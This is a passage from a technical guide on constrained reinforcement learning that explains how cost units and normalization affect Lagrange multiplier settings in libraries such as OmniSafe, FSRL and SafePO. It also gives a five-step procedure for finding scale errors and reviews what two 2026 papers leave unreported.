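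They also trained a simulated humanoid to run fast while using little energy, then multiplied the energy penalty by 10. Policies trained on weighted sums no longer ran well, while those from multi-objective MPO still did. The researchers measured each set of policies by the area its trade-off curve covers, which should grow tenfold when the penalty does. The area grew by a factor of about 12 for multi-objective MPO, from 5.9 million to 69 million, but only about 5 for the weighted sums, from 5.0 million to 26 million, or about half of the expected area.

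The budgets are not in units of reward or cost, but the method also has no setting for a cost limit. An engineer who wants at most 25 unsafe steps per episode has to train policies with different budgets and pick one that meets the limit. Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge that training over many budgets takes a lot of computation. They consider budgets more useful when nobody knows in advance what limit is achievable, for example when it is unclear how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task.

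A fixed budget also gives every objective the same influence, whether or not its critic's values contain useful information. If the robot is already safe and the cost critic's values differ only by errors of 0.001, the code lowers the temperature until those errors use up the whole budget. A minimum temperature would prevent this, but it would be in units of cost, so the method would depend on the cost's scale again.

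An engineer could combine budgets with a cost limit by raising the cost budget when the robot exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. The budget would then serve the same purpose as λ, and its learning rate would again depend on the units of cost.

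## Checking a training setup for scale errors

Every method described so far still has at least one setting in units of cost, even if it is only the cost limit. An engineer can find these settings, and any errors in them, in five steps, the first of which needs only the source code.

### 1. Trace the units

An engineer can check for scale errors by following the cost from the environment to the critic, the policy loss and the dual update, and writing down its unit at each point. For PPO-Lagrangian in OmniSafe with both advantage switches on, the result of this check depends on the cost normalizer.

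| Point in the code | Cost normalizer off | Cost normalizer on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost from the environment | cost | cost |
| Cost in the buffer and the critic's targets | cost | no unit |
| Cost advantage | cost | no unit |
| Reward advantage | no unit | no unit |
| λ | 1/cost | no unit |
| Logged episode cost and violation | cost | cost |
| η, plain rule | 1/cost² | 1/cost |
| η, Adam | 1/cost | no unit |

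The units of λ and η follow from the other rows. The reward advantage has no unit, so λ times the cost advantage must have none either, which gives λ the inverse of the cost advantage's unit. Under the plain rule, η converts a violation into a change in λ. Turning on the normalizer therefore changes the unit of η, even if its value stays the same.

The trace also shows constants that are easy to overlook. In OmniSafe (2023), the normalizer class clips at ±1,000,000 by default, but the cost wrapper sets the clip to 5. With indicator costs and up-to-date statistics, clipping starts once fewer than 3.8% of steps are unsafe, so it affects any robot that meets a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000. At one unsafe step per 1,000, the normalized cost of that step is 5 instead of 31.6.

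The order of the wrappers can also cause a scale error. OmniSafe's action-repeat wrapper repeats each action and sums the costs, but it keeps the `info` dictionary from the last repetition only. If this wrapper surrounds the cost normalizer, `info` holds the raw cost of that single repetition, and the adapter uses it to compute the episode cost. With two repetitions per action, the episode cost used in the dual update omits about half of the unsafe steps, so a cost limit of 25 allows an actual cost of about 50. Without the normalizer, the adapter uses the summed cost and this error doesn't occur.

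A variable's name may not identify its unit. FSRL, another open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, compares a training statistic called "cost" with the limit. The engineer has to read the data collection code to see whether that statistic is an episode total.

### 2. Log the raw quantities

At each iteration, the engineer logs the raw episode cost and return, σ_R and σ_C before any standardization, λ, μ, and the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. OmniSafe already logs the cost, the return and λ. Its buffer computes σ_R but doesn't log it.

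Calculating μ is error-prone, because every normalization between the environment and the policy loss contributes a factor. Measuring it is safer. The engineer saves the raw advantages along with the final advantage that enters the loss, then uses least squares to fit

final advantage = a·A_R − b·A_C + constant

over the batch. The equivalent multiplier is b/a. For the earlier batch of four actions, with λ = 3 and both advantages standardized, the fit gives a = 0.2, b = 1.5 and μ = 7.5, which agrees with the formula. If the fit isn't exact, the samples don't all share the same scale factors, perhaps because the code standardizes each minibatch separately, or the code clips some values. The method fails when A_R and A_C are almost proportional, since many pairs of a and b then fit equally well.

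The gradient lengths show how strong the penalty is. The penalty ratio is

μ‖∇J_C‖/‖∇J_R‖,

with both gradients in raw units. It equals 1 at a constrained optimum where the limit binds. At a ratio of 0.01, the policy is training almost entirely on reward. Noise distorts both lengths, so only large departures from 1 are informative.

### 3. Run the invariance test

The engineer trains five versions of the setup: one unchanged, two with the costs and the limit multiplied by the same factor (0.1 or 10), and two with the rewards multiplied by 0.1 or 10. All other settings and the random seeds stay the same. The engineer then converts the logged costs and returns to raw units and compares the curves.

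The table lists the factors by which the effective dual step should change, calculated from the exponents derived earlier. For Adam, the effective dual step means the change in μ per update at a steady violation.

| Change | Raw advantages, plain rule | Raw advantages, Adam | Both standardized, plain rule | Both standardized, Adam | Reward standardized, cost centered, plain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
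| Costs and limit × 10 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Costs and limit × 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Rewards × 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rewards × 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern helps identify the normalization even if the documentation is wrong. For example, if multiplying the costs by 10 gives a factor of 100 under the plain rule, the code doesn't divide the cost advantages by σ_C. In setups that don't standardize the cost advantages, the initial μ also changes, so the policies can differ before λ changes.

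Next, the engineer repeats the scaled runs with η, the initial λ and any cap converted to the new units. The raw curves should now resemble those of the unchanged run. If they don't, another setting, such as a floor under σ_C, may still be in the old units.

The curves won't match exactly. Runs with the same seed start with the same networks and almost the same first batch, but small differences soon lead the robots to collect different data. The critics also have to learn values ten times larger or smaller with the same optimizer settings. To check whether the critics are responsible, the engineer can multiply only the advantages and the violation instead of the rewards and costs. If the curves match in this test but not in the original, the critics are the likely cause. Factors of 1/8 and 8 are slightly better than 0.1 and 10 here, because computers can multiply by powers of two without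 rounding.

Training five versions with ten seeds each would take about 1,150 core-hours at the 23 core-hours per run that Spoor and colleagues needed. Checking a single stored batch takes much less compute. The engineer computes the policy gradient in the original units, then multiplies the costs by ten, converts λ and computes the gradient again. Both gradients should point in the same direction. To check the dual update, the engineer runs a recorded series of violations through both versions and compares μ. These checks take seconds and catch many conversion errors, but they can't detect problems with how the critics learn or how the policy and the multiplier interact.

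### 4. Correct the settings

If the test shows an unwanted dependence on scale, the engineer can either convert η, the initial λ and any cap, or change the normalization. Converting the settings preserves the behavior of a setup that already works. Changing the normalization may avoid future conversions, but it changes how μ develops during training, so the engineer has to tune the settings again.

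Suppose an engineer moves a task between codebases. The old code used the plain dual rule with η = 0.01 and an initial λ of 0.2. The new code divides the costs and the limit by 100, so a violation of 50 becomes 0.5.

| Setup | Initial λ | η | Change in λ at this violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| New code, raw advantages in both | 20 | 100 | 50 |
| New code, separately standardized advantages in both | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |

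Dividing the costs and the cost limit by 100 makes raw cost advantages 100 times smaller, so the multiplier λ has to be 100 times larger to apply the same penalty. Each change in λ also has to be 100 times larger, but the violation that causes it is 100 times smaller, so the multiplier's learning rate η has to be 10,000 times larger.

If both codebases standardize the reward and cost advantages separately, dividing by σ_C cancels the change in the cost advantages, so λ stays the same. The violation is still 100 times smaller, so η has to be 100 times larger. A cap on λ converts the same way as λ's initial value.

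If both codebases center the cost advantages without dividing by their standard deviation, as OmniSafe does with its cost switch on, the conversion for raw advantages applies. An engineer who chose η = 1 and left λ at 0.2 would start with a penalty 100 times too weak and increase it 100 times too slowly.

If only the new code standardizes, the engineer also has to multiply λ by σ_C/σ_R, with both standard deviations measured in the old units. For σ_R = 5 and σ_C = 2, the initial λ becomes 0.08 and η becomes 0.4. These values match the old setup only while the standard deviations stay the same.

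#### If the new code uses Adam

If both codebases use Adam, the size of the violation cancels, so η converts the same way as λ. With raw advantages, η grows by a factor of 100, and with standardized ones it stays the same.

SafePO uses Adam, and no constant factor converts the plain rule to Adam, so the engineer can only match the two at a chosen violation. At a violation of 50 in the old units, the plain rule changes λ by 0.5. To match that, Adam needs η = 0.5 with standardized advantages or η = 50 with raw ones. If the violation stays at 50 for 100 updates and then drops to 5, after another 1,650 updates Adam adds about 0.28 to λ per update in the standardized case, while the plain rule adds 0.05.

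#### A port to FSRL

Moving to FSRL changes the multiplier update as well as the units. FSRL starts λ at zero and computes each new value as the sum of three terms: 0.05 times the current violation, 0.0005 times the accumulated violation and 0.1 times any increase since the last update. At a constant violation of 25, λ rises to 3.76 in the first update and drops to 1.28 in the second. If the engineer divides the costs by 100 and keeps the default coefficients, the second value is only 0.0128.

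The PPO code in FSRL standardizes reward and cost advantages within each minibatch by default, so the three gains must be 100 times larger to restore the old values of λ. It also applies PPO's clipping to the reward term but not to the cost term, and converting λ or η does not remove this difference. When clipping reduces the gradient of a sample's reward term to zero, its cost term can still change the policy.

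Even unconstrained PPO can perform very differently between codebases. In OmniSafe's benchmark, PPO's average return on the Hopper task was 2,680 in OmniSafe, 1,835 in Tianshou and 839 in Stable-Baselines3. The engineer should compare unconstrained runs before attributing a difference between codebases to the multiplier.

### 5. Evaluate on raw cost

The final evaluation has to compare the environment's own costs with a limit in the same units. The engineer can switch off the reward and cost normalizers but has to keep the observation normalizer, because the policy was trained on normalized observations. OmniSafe's developers recommend loading the saved normalizer for evaluation.

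The engineer can test the whole setup by retraining the robot with a different limit. If the limit is raised from 15 to 40, the robot's raw cost should rise to about 40, provided the limit still binds. Spoor and colleagues recommend these two limits for the goal task. They chose limits both where the return rises steeply with cost and where it rises slowly, because the best method for updating λ depended on the limit.

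The engineer should also look at each seed separately. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method can meet the limit on average while some of its runs break it.

### Symptoms and causes

Several common training problems can come from scale errors, but each has other possible causes.

| Symptom | Likely scale error | Other possible causes | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ rises but the cost doesn't fall | The code records costs as very small numbers, so μ is still small | The remaining cost is unavoidable, or the cost critic is poor | Penalty ratio: far below 1 suggests a scale error, far above 1 suggests another cause |
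| Cost and λ oscillate slowly | The effective dual step doesn't suit the speed of policy learning | Random variation, or changes in the task | Whether λ consistently peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost |
| Cost stays near zero | The costs grew but the limit didn't, or the initial λ is too large | The best policy for reward is already safe | Raw cost, the limit in raw units and λ; if λ is zero, the penalty isn't the cause |
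| The training log shows a met constraint, but the raw cost is too high | The dual update compares normalized costs with a raw limit | The evaluation uses different episodes or a different policy | Raw cost and the dual update's signal for the same episodes |
| The policy changes suddenly when violations become rare | Dividing by a small σ_C or a short cost gradient amplifies critic errors | The policy's learning rate is too high | Whether the jumps coincide with low values of σ_C or the cost gradient's length |

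Stooke and colleagues identified the quarter-cycle delay as a sign of a badly tuned multiplier. λ accumulates violations, so it keeps rising until the cost falls back to the limit, well after the cost has peaked. When the policy provides little damping, multiplying η by 10 should shorten the cycle by a factor of about 3. If the cycle length doesn't change, something else is probably causing the oscillation.

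A cost far below the limit may also mean that λ has not had time to fall. On the HalfCheetah speed task with a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian averaged a cost of 3.44 after 10 million steps in OmniSafe's benchmark and 22.26 after 35 million steps in the experiments by Spoor and colleagues. Their code also balanced the gradients, so training time may not explain the whole difference. If λ is still falling at the end of a run, a longer run or a larger effective dual step may help.

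With Adam, λ can also stay at zero after the cost exceeds the limit. OmniSafe resets a negative λ to zero, but this doesn't reset Adam's running averages. Suppose the cost has been 20 below the limit for a long time and then rises to 5 above it. Adam's average of recent gradients then takes 16 updates to change sign, and λ stays at zero until it does. The engineer can confirm this by logging Adam's average alongside the violation.

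### What a paper should report

To reuse a published λ or η, a reader needs the following information from the paper or its code:

- The cost per step, including any weights, the episode length and the limit.
- How the dual update measures cost: as an episode total, an average per step or a discounted sum.
- Any normalization of rewards, costs, advantages or gradients, with its floors and clips.
- The dual update rule, optimizer, η, initial λ, cap and number of updates.
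- λ and μ over the course of training, or σ_R and σ_C so that readers can calculate μ.
- Raw return and raw cost for each seed.

Zhang and colleagues (2026), who express driving rules in temporal logic, and Spoor and colleagues (2026) each leave out some of this information.

| Information | Spoor and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and limit | Standard task costs, all limits given | Limits given, rule weights missing |
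| Measure of cost | Discounted in the equations, apparently an episode total in the runs | Unclear whether per step or per episode |
| Normalization | Gradient balancing described, advantage standardization not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Dual rule and η | Plain rule and η given, optimizer not named | Plain rule given, η missing for the main driving runs |
| Initial λ and cap | Initial λ of 1, a cap of 100 for the controller-style rule | Neither value given |
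| λ and μ | Best fixed λ given, final learned λ and μ missing | Final λ given, μ missing |
| Raw results | Means and spread over 10 seeds | Means over 3 seeds, cost missing for most methods on one task |

Whether costs are discounted matters most for anyone copying the limits from Spoor and colleagues. Their equations use discounted costs, but their code builds on OmniSafe, which updates λ from undiscounted episode costs. Many of their measured costs are close to the limit of 25. Applying that limit to discounted costs, with their discount factor of 0.99, would make it about ten times too loose. Both papers link to their code, where readers can find many of the missing settings.

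The missing information also makes the results of Zhang and colleagues harder to interpret. In their driving tests, they tried three dual learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01. The smallest left λ at 0.00 after rounding but had the lowest collision rate, 0.160, so the penalty may have had little to do with the differences in collision rate. On a second task, where a robot moves between colored zones, they changed the limit and the dual learning rate together in at least three of the four settings, so readers can't separate the two effects.

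On that second task, one version of the method ended with λ = 0.0048, a reward of 17.86 and a wall-collision rate of 4.3%. Unconstrained PPO had a reward of 17.95 and a collision rate of 3.7%. If the code standardized both advantages, cost had about 0.5% of the weight of reward by the end of training, which would explain why the results were similar. If it used raw advantages, the strength of the penalty depends on the missing rule weights.
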